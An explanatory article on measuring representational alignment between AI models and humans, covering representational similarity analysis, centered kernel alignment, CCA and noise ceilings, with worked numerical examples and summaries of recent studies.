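# Measuring whether an AI model's representations match human concepts

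## What it means for a model and a person to share concepts

A concept is a category or property that a person can apply to things, such as "bird" or "dangerous". A neural network trained on images or text also learns to treat some inputs alike and others differently. Researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning have developed methods to check whether its groupings match the human ones. This field is often called representational alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. The paper traces the underlying question to John Locke, who wondered whether anyone could find out if two people experience the same colour differently.

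### Activations, layers and vectors

A neural network is a chain of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a new list to the next layer. Each number in the new list is called an activation and is the output of one of the layer's units, or neurons. In a layer of 512 units, a picture of a robin produces 512 activations. This list is a vector, and its numbers work like coordinates. Two numbers fix a point on a map, and 512 numbers fix a point in a space of 512 dimensions. The vector that a layer produces for an input is the model's representation of that input. The input, whether a word, a sentence or an image, is called a stimulus. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack the vectors for N stimuli into a matrix with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. Most measures in the field start from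 two such matrices.

Two representations can't be compared by matching column 17 of one matrix with column 17 of the other, because the order of the units carries no meaning. Shuffling the units of a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Two networks trained from different random starting values need not put the same signal on the same unit, and one may spread over hundreds of units what the other carries on a few. They may also have different numbers of units. Comparing a network with a person is even harder, because a brain scan measures small volumes of tissue, none of which corresponds to unit 17.

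### Comparing relations instead of items

Shepard and Chipman proposed a way around this in 1970, which they called second-order isomorphism. It requires only that the relations among representations correspond, whereas a first-order match would require one system's representation of a robin to resemble the other's. If robin is closer to sparrow than to penguin in the model, and a person also finds robin more like sparrow than like penguin, the two agree on that comparison whatever the representations are made of. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* says this correspondence "concerns relations among relations". Distances are measured within each system, so the two systems don't need to have the same number of units or the same ordering of them.

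Rotating a map changes the coordinates of places on it but not the distances between them. If one town is at (3, 0) and another is at (0, 4), with kilometres as the unit, they are 5 km apart. A quarter-turn anticlockwise moves them to (0, 3) and (−4, 0), which are still 5 km apart. A measure based on distances is therefore invariant to rotation, meaning that its score stays the same when the representation is rotated. Doubling the scale of the map doubles every distance but keeps their proportions, so a measure that uses only proportions is also invariant to scaling. Stretching the original map to twice its width from east to west changes the layout itself, because the two towns end up about 7.2 km apart while towns on the same north–south line stay the same distance apart.

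Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore that last kind of change, and choosing a measure means taking a position on what counts as the same representation. Klabunde and colleagues list six families of transformation that researchers have treated as harmless, from reordering the units, through rotation, scaling and shifting, up to any invertible linear map with a shift added. Some researchers argue for ignoring all invertible linear maps because the next layer of the network could undo them without altering the network's behaviour. Others object that when a layer has more units than there are stimuli, an invertible linear map can usually turn any layout of the stimuli into any other, so a measure that ignores these maps rates nearly everything as identical. Even rotation is not always harmless, because some word representations have axes with a fixed meaning, such as a scale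 from "bright" to "dark", and a rotation scrambles them.

### Four claims about "bird"

The claim that a model has the human concept of a bird can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the model draws the same distinctions as a person. For example, it separates photographs of robins, penguins and ostriches from photographs of bats and aeroplanes. Researchers test this by comparing the model's labels with people's, or by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a photograph shows a bird. But a model can agree with people for the wrong reason. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Similarly, a network that had learned "object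 against the sky" would do well on most bird photographs but fail on penguins and aeroplanes. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the model and the person reach their answers in the same way. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to two sorting algorithms that produce the same sorted list by very different steps.

Saying that a model shares the geometry of human concepts is a stronger claim than saying that it draws the same distinctions. People can tell birds from other things, but they also find a robin more similar to a sparrow than to a penguin, and a bat more similar to a bird than a lorry is. The model has the same geometry if the distances between its representations follow the same pattern. Representational similarity analysis tests this by correlating the two systems' tables of pairwise distances. Centered kernel alignment compares tables of inner products, a related measure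 of closeness. In triplet tasks, the person and the model each pick the odd one out of three items. A model can draw the right distinctions without having the right geometry. According to the research that Muttenthaler and colleagues review, more accurate image classifiers often match human similarity judgements less well.

One can also ask whether the model's representation of a bird serves the same function as a person's. Between two networks, researchers can test this by model stitching, in which they connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other through a small trained map. If the combined network still recognises birds, the first network's representation contains the information the second needs, in a form it can use. Researchers cannot stitch a network to a person, so they test the match indirectly by fitting a regression from the model's activations to human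 judgements or brain responses and checking its predictions on new stimuli.

Two systems' representations can do the same work without having the same geometry, as a thought experiment in the survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrates. One system carries signal A on 99% of its neurons and signal B on 1%; a second system has the proportions reversed. The two score as identical under regression, because each signal can be recovered from either system. They score as very different under representational similarity analysis, because A dominates the distances in one and B in the other. Both results are correct. Representations can also have the same geometry without doing the same work. For example, the vector for a bird may sit in the right place relative to its neighbours while later layers make no use of it. For this sort of reason, Rane and colleagues warn that a correspondence between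 representations does not guarantee that a model uses a concept as a human does.

The strongest claim is that the model's representation refers to the same things as the human concept, in this case birds. Rane and colleagues discuss this claim using W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. Everything the linguist can observe fits "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" and "momentary stage of a rabbit" equally well. Similarly, every photograph of a bird is also a photograph of undetached bird parts, so the labels, the distances and the stitching results could all be the same under either reading. None of the methods tests reference directly, and philosophical theories of reference differ over what would settle the question. Shared structure alone seems to be weak evidence because, as *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based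 Analysis of the Notion* notes, a long enough search can find some mapping between any two patterns.

Shared concepts matter for AI safety because an objective defined using a concept inside a model can have the wrong target if that concept differs from the one people meant. For example, some researchers look for a dimension in a model's activations that correlates with honesty, then shift the activations along it. If the dimension tracks confident phrasing instead, the model's phrasing will become more confident. Mismatched concepts can also cause errors when a system infers what people want from their behaviour. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane without knowing what it is. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian knows will conclude that the pedestrian wants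 to be hit by a bicycle. The researchers reproduced this error in simulated mazes where some travellers did not realise that they could walk through certain blocks. When these blocks stood in front of their preferred goal, the travellers went to the other one, and an algorithm that inferred only preferences wrongly assigned high confidence to their preferring that other goal. An algorithm that also inferred how the travellers understood the maze identified their preference correctly, and the judgements of 100 human participants were much closer to its results. These simple mazes cannot show how often such errors occur in deployed systems, but they do show that inferring values more carefully will not correct a wrong assumption about concepts.

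### What people contribute to the comparison

A model's representations can be copied out in full. A person's cannot, and each way of getting at them records something slightly different.

Pairwise rating is the most direct method. Participants rate the similarity of two pictures on a scale, and researchers average the ratings into a table they can compare with the model's distances. The number of ratings grows quickly, because n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty pictures need 190 ratings, while the 1,854 objects of the THINGS dataset would need about 1.7 million. People also use rating scales differently, so two participants who find a pair equally similar may give it different ratings.

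Arranging items on a screen is faster. The participant drags pictures until similar ones are close together, and placing a picture sets its distance from all the others at once. A person may want the penguin near the robin because both are birds, and near the seal because both live in cold water, but want the robin and the seal far apart. Each further consideration makes it harder to fit these distances on a flat screen. Repeating the task with different subsets of the pictures eases the problem.

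In a triplet task, the participant sees three items and picks the odd one out, or says which of two is closer to the third. The task needs no rating scale, and the third item provides context for the comparison. For example, a robin and a penguin belong together when the third item is a lorry, but some people will pair the penguin with a seal if the seal replaces the lorry. Each choice carries little information, so researchers collect many choices and fit a model to them to estimate the distances between the items.

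Brain recordings do not require people to judge similarity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) follows changes in blood oxygen across small volumes of the brain, and electroencephalography (EEG) picks up voltages at the scalp. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that such indirect measures can distort or exaggerate features relative to the information available to the brain itself. Still, brain data and similarity judgements often agree. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of neuroimaging work, describes an early fMRI study in which the layout of object categories in visual cortex closely resembled the layout derived from people's similarity judgements. More recently, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) compared fMRI recordings of eight people looking at 906 photographs with language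 models' representations of written captions for the same photographs. Models tuned to represent the meaning of whole sentences matched both the brain data and human similarity judgements better than models trained to predict the next word. The caption representations also matched the judgements better than features from vision-only models did, although the language models had never processed an image. A good match to human data on pictures therefore does not prove that a system processes pictures as people do.

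Category labels are the easiest data to collect, but they provide the least information about geometry, because a label records only which side of a boundary an item falls on. They become more informative when researchers look at individual errors. Two systems that are each right 90% of the time may fail on the same photographs or on entirely different ones, and only shared errors suggest that they rely on similar features.

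### The noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently on another day, so no model can match all their answers perfectly. The right standard is the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach given this variation, rather than a score of 1.

The usual estimate of the ceiling leaves out one person at a time. Suppose ten people have each rated the same 190 pairs. Each person's ratings are correlated with the average of the other nine people's ratings, and the mean of the ten correlations is, say, 0.60. This figure is a little too low, because an average over nine people still contains some of their individual noise. Including the left-out person in the average gives a figure that is a little too high, say 0.66, because each person is then compared partly with themselves. The ceiling lies between the two. A model whose correlation with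 each person averages 0.45 has therefore reached between about two thirds and three quarters of what was possible. The model has to be compared with individual people, because its correlation with the group average would be higher and isn't comparable to this ceiling.

Dividing by the ceiling makes scores from noisy and clean data easier to compare, and Bavaresco and colleagues do this when they compare the geometry of different brain regions. In the same paper, they also predict the response of each small volume of brain tissue, but they leave those scores uncorrected because, they argue, such a correction can confuse data quality with effect size.

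The calculation also treats every difference between people as noise, but some of the differences are real, and more data will not remove them. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work that found individual differences in how people represent animals. They also cite a comparison of 1,010 word meanings across 41 languages, in which number and kinship terms matched well across languages and words for natural kinds, such as "bird", matched much less well. If half the participants group animals by ancestry and the other half by habitat, the average describes a concept that none of them holds, and a model that matched one half exactly could score below a model that matched nobody.

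## Representational similarity analysis

Comparing relations instead of items became a routine laboratory method after 2008, when the neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini published a procedure for it called representational similarity analysis (RSA). *Representational maps in the brain* describes an early application that compared people and monkeys. The researchers scanned the people with fMRI and recorded from neurons in the monkeys while both looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects. They produced a table of distances among the same pictures for each species, and could then compare the two tables.

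### The procedure on four pictures

Researchers first present the same set of stimuli to both systems. Within each system, they then compute the distance between every pair of stimuli and enter it in a dissimilarity matrix, a square table with one row and one column per stimulus. The diagonal holds zeros, because nothing differs from itself, and the half below the diagonal repeats the half above it. In an invented example with pictures of a robin, a penguin, a bat and a plane, each matrix therefore has six usable entries. The model in this example groups them by whether they can fly, so the robin, the bat and the plane are close together and the penguin is farther away.

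| Pair | Human distance | Model distance | Human rank | Model rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin–penguin | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| robin–bat | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| penguin–bat | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| bat–plane | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| robin–plane | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| penguin–plane | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The next step is to correlate the two columns of distances. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends correlating the ranks instead of the raw distances, because a brain scan may reflect the underlying distances non-linearly. A model then only has to predict which pairs are further apart, not by how much. For m entries without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank for one entry. Here m is 6 and the squared differences add up to 22, so the correlation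 is 1 − 132/210, or 0.37. The largest difference in rank is for the robin and the penguin, the pair people put closest together.

Spearman's correlation can be higher for a crude model than for a detailed one. Suppose one model only separates animals from planes, so it assigns one distance to the three animal pairs and a larger one to the three pairs with a plane. It scores 0.88 against the human distances. A second model ranks all six pairs as people do, except that it puts robin–penguin third instead of first, and it scores only 0.83. Nili and colleagues therefore recommend Kendall's tau-a when some models predict ties. Tau-a is the number of pairs of distances that the two systems order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. Tied pairs count only towards the total. On this measure the detailed model scores 0.73 and the crude one 0.60.

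### Testing the score

A standard significance test for a correlation assumes that the observations are independent, and the entries of a dissimilarity matrix are not. Each of the four pictures contributes to three of the six entries, so if the photograph of the bat is blurred and its representation shifts, all three of the bat's distances change together. The distances also constrain one another. If the robin is 2 from the penguin and 4 from the bat, the penguin and the bat must be between 2 and 6 apart. The error becomes serious with larger sets. The brain data that Nili and colleagues use as an example cover 92 images, which give 4,186 entries. With a test that treated these entries as independent, a correlation of 0.04 would count as significant.

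Researchers therefore shuffle the picture names in one matrix at random, which moves whole rows and columns together, and compute the correlation again. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of labellings that score at least as high as the correct one. The four pictures in the example have only 24 possible labellings, so researchers can try them all. Seven of the 24, including the correct one, score at least 0.37, the correct labelling's correlation, which gives a p-value of 0.29. One wrong labelling scores 0.94. The example therefore provides no evidence that the model and the people are related, and with so few pictures even a perfect match could not bring the p-value below 0.04.

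Shuffling labels tests whether two matrices are related for the people in the experiment, but not whether the relation would hold for other people. Nili and colleagues use this test on real fMRI data from four people, too few to generalize from. With twelve simulated subjects, they instead test whether the correlation is consistently above zero across subjects. To compare two models on the real data, they repeatedly resample the images and check how stable the difference in score is.

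Finally, researchers compare the score with the noise ceiling, which they calculate as they do for ratings, but with whole matrices instead of lists. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* gives a separate ceiling for each brain region and each moment of an EEG recording. Because noise lowers the ceiling, a correlation of 0.2 in a noisy region can be a better result than 0.3 in a clean one.

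Nili and colleagues also tested the procedure on simulated data, where the right answer was known. They constructed a layout of 92 patterns that resembled human visual cortex, with animate and inanimate clusters and a smaller cluster of faces, and added noise to simulate the twelve subjects. Of the candidate models, the true layout scored highest and reached the noise ceiling. A model with the categories but not the finer structure within them came second, scoring significantly lower. With a real brain, researchers can't be sure that the right model is among the candidates.

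### Choosing the distance and the layer

RSA needs a measure of the distance between two vectors, and researchers use several. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors, so it is unaffected by their length. Correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation across units, is unaffected by both length and any constant added to every unit.

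The choice of distance measure can decide the result. Suppose a layer has three units and produces (12, 0, 0) for the penguin, (4, 1, 0) for the robin, (3, 2, 0) for the bat and (1, 3, 0) for the plane. The penguin's vector is much longer than the rest, perhaps because the photograph has high contrast. Euclidean distance therefore puts the penguin far from the other three, and the six distances fall in the same order as in the flight model, so the score against the human distances is again 0.37. Cosine distance ignores the penguin's length and gives a perfect score of 1.00. Now suppose that the robin's picture raises all three units by 10, for a reason unrelated to birds.

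| Distance | Correlation with human distances | After adding 10 to every unit for the robin |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All of these scores are valid. If later layers respond to a pattern's strength, its length is part of what the layer represents, and a measure should count it. If they respond only to the pattern's direction, Euclidean distance adds an irrelevant difference. The example also shows that a score of 0.37 can have quite different causes, since here it doesn't depend on flight or any other property of animals.

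Brain data add a difficulty, because researchers have to estimate activity patterns from noisy recordings before they can measure the distances between them. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) found that the usual method, linear regression, introduces its own structure into the matrix, particularly with fMRI. A model can then match or fail to match a pattern that the analysis created.

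The result also depends on which layer of the network supplies the vectors. Bavaresco and colleagues compared language models' representations of photo captions with fMRI recordings. One model, Qwen3 Embedding, best matched brain regions that respond to faces and bodies at layer 24, and a region that responds to places at layer 31. Each match was very low where the other peaked, so a researcher who examined only layer 24 would conclude that the model had almost nothing in common with the place region. Like many others, Bavaresco and colleagues report the best layer for each participant, which tends to raise the score because the highest of many noisy values is partly due to chance. Even so, the representations explained less than half of the explainable variance in the brain's distances. The match was better when the human data came from participants who arranged 100 of the photographs by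 similarity. With the best captions, it came close to the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

### Features that dominate the distances

All of these distances give more weight to some features of the stimuli than to others, and the weights need not match how the system uses those features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied this in networks whose task they controlled completely. In the simplest experiment, a small network received strings of binary digits and had to output two features of each string. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The two features were independent and equally important to the task, and the network learned to output both perfectly on new strings.

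In the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance (the spread of the representations across inputs) than the hard feature. When the researchers plotted the inputs along the two directions of greatest spread, they saw two clusters, defined by the easy feature alone. Someone looking at the plot would not have guessed that the network also computed the hard feature. Learning order explained part of the imbalance, since teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. Features present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%.

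Lampinen and colleagues shifted the representations along the direction of each feature and could reverse the network's answer about either one without affecting its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, so its small share did not mean that the network made little use of it.

Variance matters to RSA because squared distances add up across features. Suppose that a change in the easy feature moves a network's representation by 3 units and a change in the hard feature moves it by 1 unit at right angles. The squared distance between two inputs is then 9E + H, where E is 1 if they differ in the easy feature and 0 otherwise, and H is defined the same way for the hard feature. A second network computes the same easy feature but a different hard one, so its squared distances are 9E + K, where K is 1 if the inputs differ in that other hard feature and 0 otherwise. If the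 features vary independently over a large set of inputs, the correlation between the two networks' squared distances is 81/82, or 0.99. A third network computes the same features as the first, but with the strengths reversed, so its squared distances are E + 9H. Its correlation with the first is only 18/82, or 0.22. RSA would therefore rate the first network as far more similar to the second, which computes a different hard feature, than to the third, which computes the same two features.

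Lampinen and colleagues found this kind of reversal in trained networks. They trained five networks for each of several pairs of features and compared them all by RSA. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that only read off single digits. The first analysis used Euclidean distance, which is directly sensitive to variance, but cosine distance gave much the same results.

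A high RSA score between a model and a person may therefore show only that they share the easy features, such as whether a picture contains an animal. Lampinen and colleagues also speculate that if learning in the brain has the same bias, the most complex signals may lie in the small part of the variance that barely affects RSA scores. A model could then explain most of the brain data without capturing those signals.

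The direction of the bias is less certain in large models than in these small networks, which learned artificial tasks. Some of these networks reversed the pattern. Residual networks, a common type of image classifier, gave more variance to shape than to colour when they learned from pictures of single objects, although they had learned colour faster. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, often favoured simple features near the output and structural ones in earlier layers. But the arithmetic holds for any system, so an RSA score alone cannot show which features two systems share. The choice of stimuli can also either produce agreement between unrelated systems (a "mimic effect") or change the score for the same two systems (a "modulation effect").

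### Recent comparisons with people

Outside researchers cannot access the activations of many commercial models, so in recent studies they often ask the model for ratings, as they would ask a person, and compute distances from those ratings. The resulting matrix describes the structure of the model's judgements, not the geometry of any layer.

*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) used 360 photographs of rocks, twelve from each of 30 geological types. The researchers asked several vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. The models' ratings agreed strongly with people's when the researchers averaged the ratings by rock type, but only modestly for individual pairs. They attributed the weaker agreement to noise, since most pairs had only one or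 two human ratings.

If people and a model use the same dimensions but weight them differently, the correlation between their matrices will be low, as it was for the networks with reversed strengths. Sanders and colleagues therefore also turned the model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map, rotated and stretched it to fit the human map, and compared the two one dimension at a time. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for the contrast between red and green. With a ten-dimensional map, the red-green correlation rose to 0.80. Two extra dimensions of pure noise would be very unlikely to cause such a rise across 360 images, so the model's ratings probably did contain the colour information, spread over more dimensions than the first map had.

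The maps also predicted how people categorise rocks. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten categories. A standard psychological model predicts their choices by adding up how similar a rock is to the remembered members of each category. When Sanders and colleagues gave this model the map from human similarity ratings, it explained 83.5% of the variance in people's choices, compared with 89.5% for GPT-4o's map and 55.0% for a map from an ordinary image classifier. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's ratings are a less noisy version of the human ones, which is plausible because the human data are sparse. GPT-4o's advantage shrank to less than one percentage point (92.8% against 92.1%) when the psychological model could weight the dimensions and use five more. All of the evidence comes from rocks, which differ mainly in visible properties such as grain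 and colour.

Models can differ more from people on language. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) collected 240 sentences that were conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic or in the slang of people born around 2000. Half were altered versions without the relevant quality, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". More than 200 undergraduates and four language models rated the sentences on 40 questions, including whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. The researchers first correlated the ratings of people and models directly. They then treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a vector, computed the distances between sentences, and correlated the resulting matrices for people and models. They repeated this with a stricter instruction to the models.

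| Model | Ratings, first instruction | Distances, first instruction | Ratings, second instruction | Distances, second instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, all but Llama under the first instruction, the models matched human ratings better than they matched the human similarity structure. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from differently organised representations. This is possible, but the two columns aren't strictly comparable. The researchers describe averaging the ratings over all the sentences in a category before correlating them, which removes much of the noise, whereas the distances depend on individual sentences. Some of the gap between the two matches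 would therefore appear even if the model organised the sentences exactly as people do.

A noise ceiling could show how far the models fall short of human agreement, but the published one is hard to use. The study reports the agreement between two random halves of the participants as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. Only the models' instructions differed, so human agreement should not have changed. GPT-4's score of 0.64 is about two thirds of the first ceiling and four fifths of the second. Larger models did not consistently match people better. Across Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, the match improved for sarcasm and slang but fell from 0.70 to 0.31 for emotional sentences.

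A comparison that includes brain recordings separates prediction from geometry more clearly. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) recorded one person telling eight stories and 22 others listening to them, using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. Another 20 people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, such as motion, emotion and animacy. The researchers used the ratings to model the speaker's brain activity, then used that to predict the listeners' brain activity. Predictions based on the human ratings and on each of the five models' ratings were about equally accurate.

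They then applied RSA to the ten dimensions themselves, not to the words. For each set of ratings, they measured how similarly each pair of dimensions linked the speaker's brain regions to the listeners', giving a matrix with 45 entries. The models' matrices differed from the human one. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were closer to it than GPT-3.5 was, and animacy was furthest from its human position. The human and model ratings thus predicted the listeners' brain activity equally well even though their dimensions were arranged differently, just as two systems can match under regression and differ under RSA. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' lack of bodily and social experience. Their data do not test that explanation, because all five models learned largely from text and the study included no model with such experience for comparison.

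## Centered kernel alignment and related geometric measures

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) has become one of the most common ways to compare one neural network with another. It uses inner products where RSA uses distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for this purpose, but statisticians had known its simplest form, the RV coefficient, since 1976.

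### Computing CKA for two networks

In an invented example, a layer has two units, one of which responds more strongly to animals and the other to things that fly. The first step is to center the activations by subtracting each unit's average over all the stimuli. The animal unit below averages 7 and the flight unit 4. A second network has the same two units with the strengths reversed.

| Picture | First network, raw | First network, centered | Second network, centered |
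|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (10, 5) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Penguin | (10, 3) | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Plane | (4, 5) | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Lorry | (4, 3) | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |

The second step is to compute the inner product of every pair of pictures by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For the robin and the penguin, it is 3×3 + 1×(−1) = 8 in the first network and 1×1 + 3×(−3) = −8 in the second. A positive value means the two pictures lie on the same side of the average picture, and a negative value means they lie on opposite sides. The results fill one 4 × 4 matrix per network, K for the first and L for the second. The two matrices agree on the diagonal, where every entry is 10, and on robin–lorry and penguin–plane, where every entry is −10. For each of the other four pairs, the entry is 8 in one matrix and −8 in the other.

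The last step measures how far the two matrices overlap. Write ⟨K, L⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries. Then

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ ⟨L, L⟩).

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is 288, while ⟨K, K⟩ and ⟨L, L⟩ are both 1,312, so CKA is 288/1,312. This equals 18/82, or about 0.22.

The same number comes from comparing units instead of pictures. If X and Y hold the centered activations of the two networks, with one row per picture, then

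CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. YᵀX contains the inner product of every unit in one network with every unit in the other. The two animal units give 12, the two flight units give 12, and the mixed pairs give 0, so the numerator is again 288. This form saves work when there are more stimuli than units. With 10,000 pictures and 512 units, a matrix between pictures has 100 million entries and a matrix between units about 262,000.

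Both networks in the example hold the same information, since tripling one unit and dividing the other by three converts the first network into the second. CKA is low because the stronger feature in each network outweighs the weaker by nine to one, which is also why RSA gave 18/82 for the networks with reversed strengths in the previous section. The result does not depend on the small number of pictures, because any two independent features of unit variance give 18/82 if one network scales them by 3 and 1 and the other by 1 and 3.

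The kernel is the function that measures how close two stimuli are. The linear kernel is the inner product. A common alternative, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, falls from 1 towards 0 as two stimuli move apart, at a rate set by its bandwidth. With a small bandwidth, only close neighbours count, so the score reflects local structure more than the overall layout, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and most later work uses the linear one.

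### Finding the same layer in different networks

Before 2019, researchers often compared networks using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of one network's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the stimuli. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Because the weights can be any size, CCA ignores how strongly a network carries each feature, and it gives the two networks in the example a perfect score of 1.00.

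Kornblith and colleagues objected to ignoring strength. One reason was that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps can't tell the representations of wide layers apart, as described earlier. They also argued that strength carries information, because networks that start from different random values develop similar directions of greatest variance, and gradient descent, the usual training method, learns along high-variance directions first.

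"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on a question with a presumed right answer. It used ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, trained from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, the most similar layer in another copy should be the one in the same position. Guessing would find it about 10% of the time. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time. CCA managed 1.4% or 10.6%, depending on how its correlations were averaged, and two variants designed to discount low-variance directions scored between 9.9% and 15.1%. Linear regression from one layer to the other reached 45.4%. Without its normalization, linear CKA found the right layer only 22.2% of the time.

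This is good evidence that CKA detects something stable about how these networks develop, but weaker evidence against CCA in general. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, all of the measures did better than chance, and one version of CCA was among the best. The test also checks only whether the right layer ranks first, so it doesn't establish what a score of 0.6 means, or whether 0.6 between a model and a brain is comparable to 0.6 between two models.

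In the same paper, Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two networks shared were mainly the few with the most variance. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA between a model and a person, like a high RSA score, may therefore reflect only broad categories.

### Five measures on the same pair of networks

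Procrustes distance and an angular version of CKA often appear beside CKA. Procrustes distance centers both sets of points, scales them to the same overall size, rotates or reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining mismatch. It can be expressed as an angle, with 0° for a perfect fit. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) shows that the main difference between its formula and that of linear CKA is that CKA squares the overlaps between the two networks, which gives the dominant features more weight. The paper also points out that the angle whose cosine is the CKA score is a true distance, so two networks that are both close to a third by this measure cannot be far from each other.

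Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure than CKA. For each stimulus, researchers list its k closest stimuli in each system and calculate how much the two lists overlap. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid that computes CKA only over pairs that are neighbours in both systems. It becomes ordinary CKA when every pair counts as neighbours.

The last column of the table gives each measure's result for the two networks in the example.

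| Measure | Ignores | Sensitive to | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | High-variance features, outlying stimuli | 0 to 1 | 0.22 |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | Relative strength of features; with ranks, only the order of the distances | −1 to 1 | −0.32 with squared distances, 0.50 with ranks |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, shifts | All directions equally, including faint and noisy ones | 0 to 1 | 1.00 |
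| Procrustes distance | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | The whole layout, with less weight on dominant features than in CKA | 0° to 90° | 53° |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts, all distances beyond the neighbours | Which stimuli are closest, choice of k | 0 to 1 | 0 |

The scores range from no agreement to perfect agreement. The robin's nearest neighbour is the penguin in the first network and the plane in the second, so the two networks share no nearest neighbours. The low scores correctly reflect this difference in geometry, while the perfect score from CCA correctly reflects that both networks can draw the same distinctions. But CCA would still give 1.00 if the second network represented flight at a thousandth of its present strength. With real data, such faint directions are mostly noise, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity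 with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that CCA becomes unstable when some directions are much weaker than others.

### Why RSA and CKA usually agree

RSA and CKA are closely related. If we subtract each row's and each column's average from a table of squared Euclidean distances, then add back the overall average, every entry becomes −2 times the corresponding centered inner product. Comparing two tables in this form gives the linear CKA score, so *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* can apply its results on CKA to centered RSA. Researchers can also compute CKA for people, whose activations they don't have, if they are willing to treat dissimilarity ratings as squared distances.

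Ordinary RSA leaves out the diagonal and subtracts a single average from all the remaining entries, which is why it gives −0.32 in the example while CKA gives 0.22. The diagonal, where the two networks agree perfectly, contributes 400 to the total overlap of 288, so without it the overlap is −112. The diagonal matters less in a larger table. With ten photographs of each kind instead of one, each producing the same activations as the original photograph of its kind, the RSA score on squared distances would rise to 0.19 while CKA stayed at 0.22.

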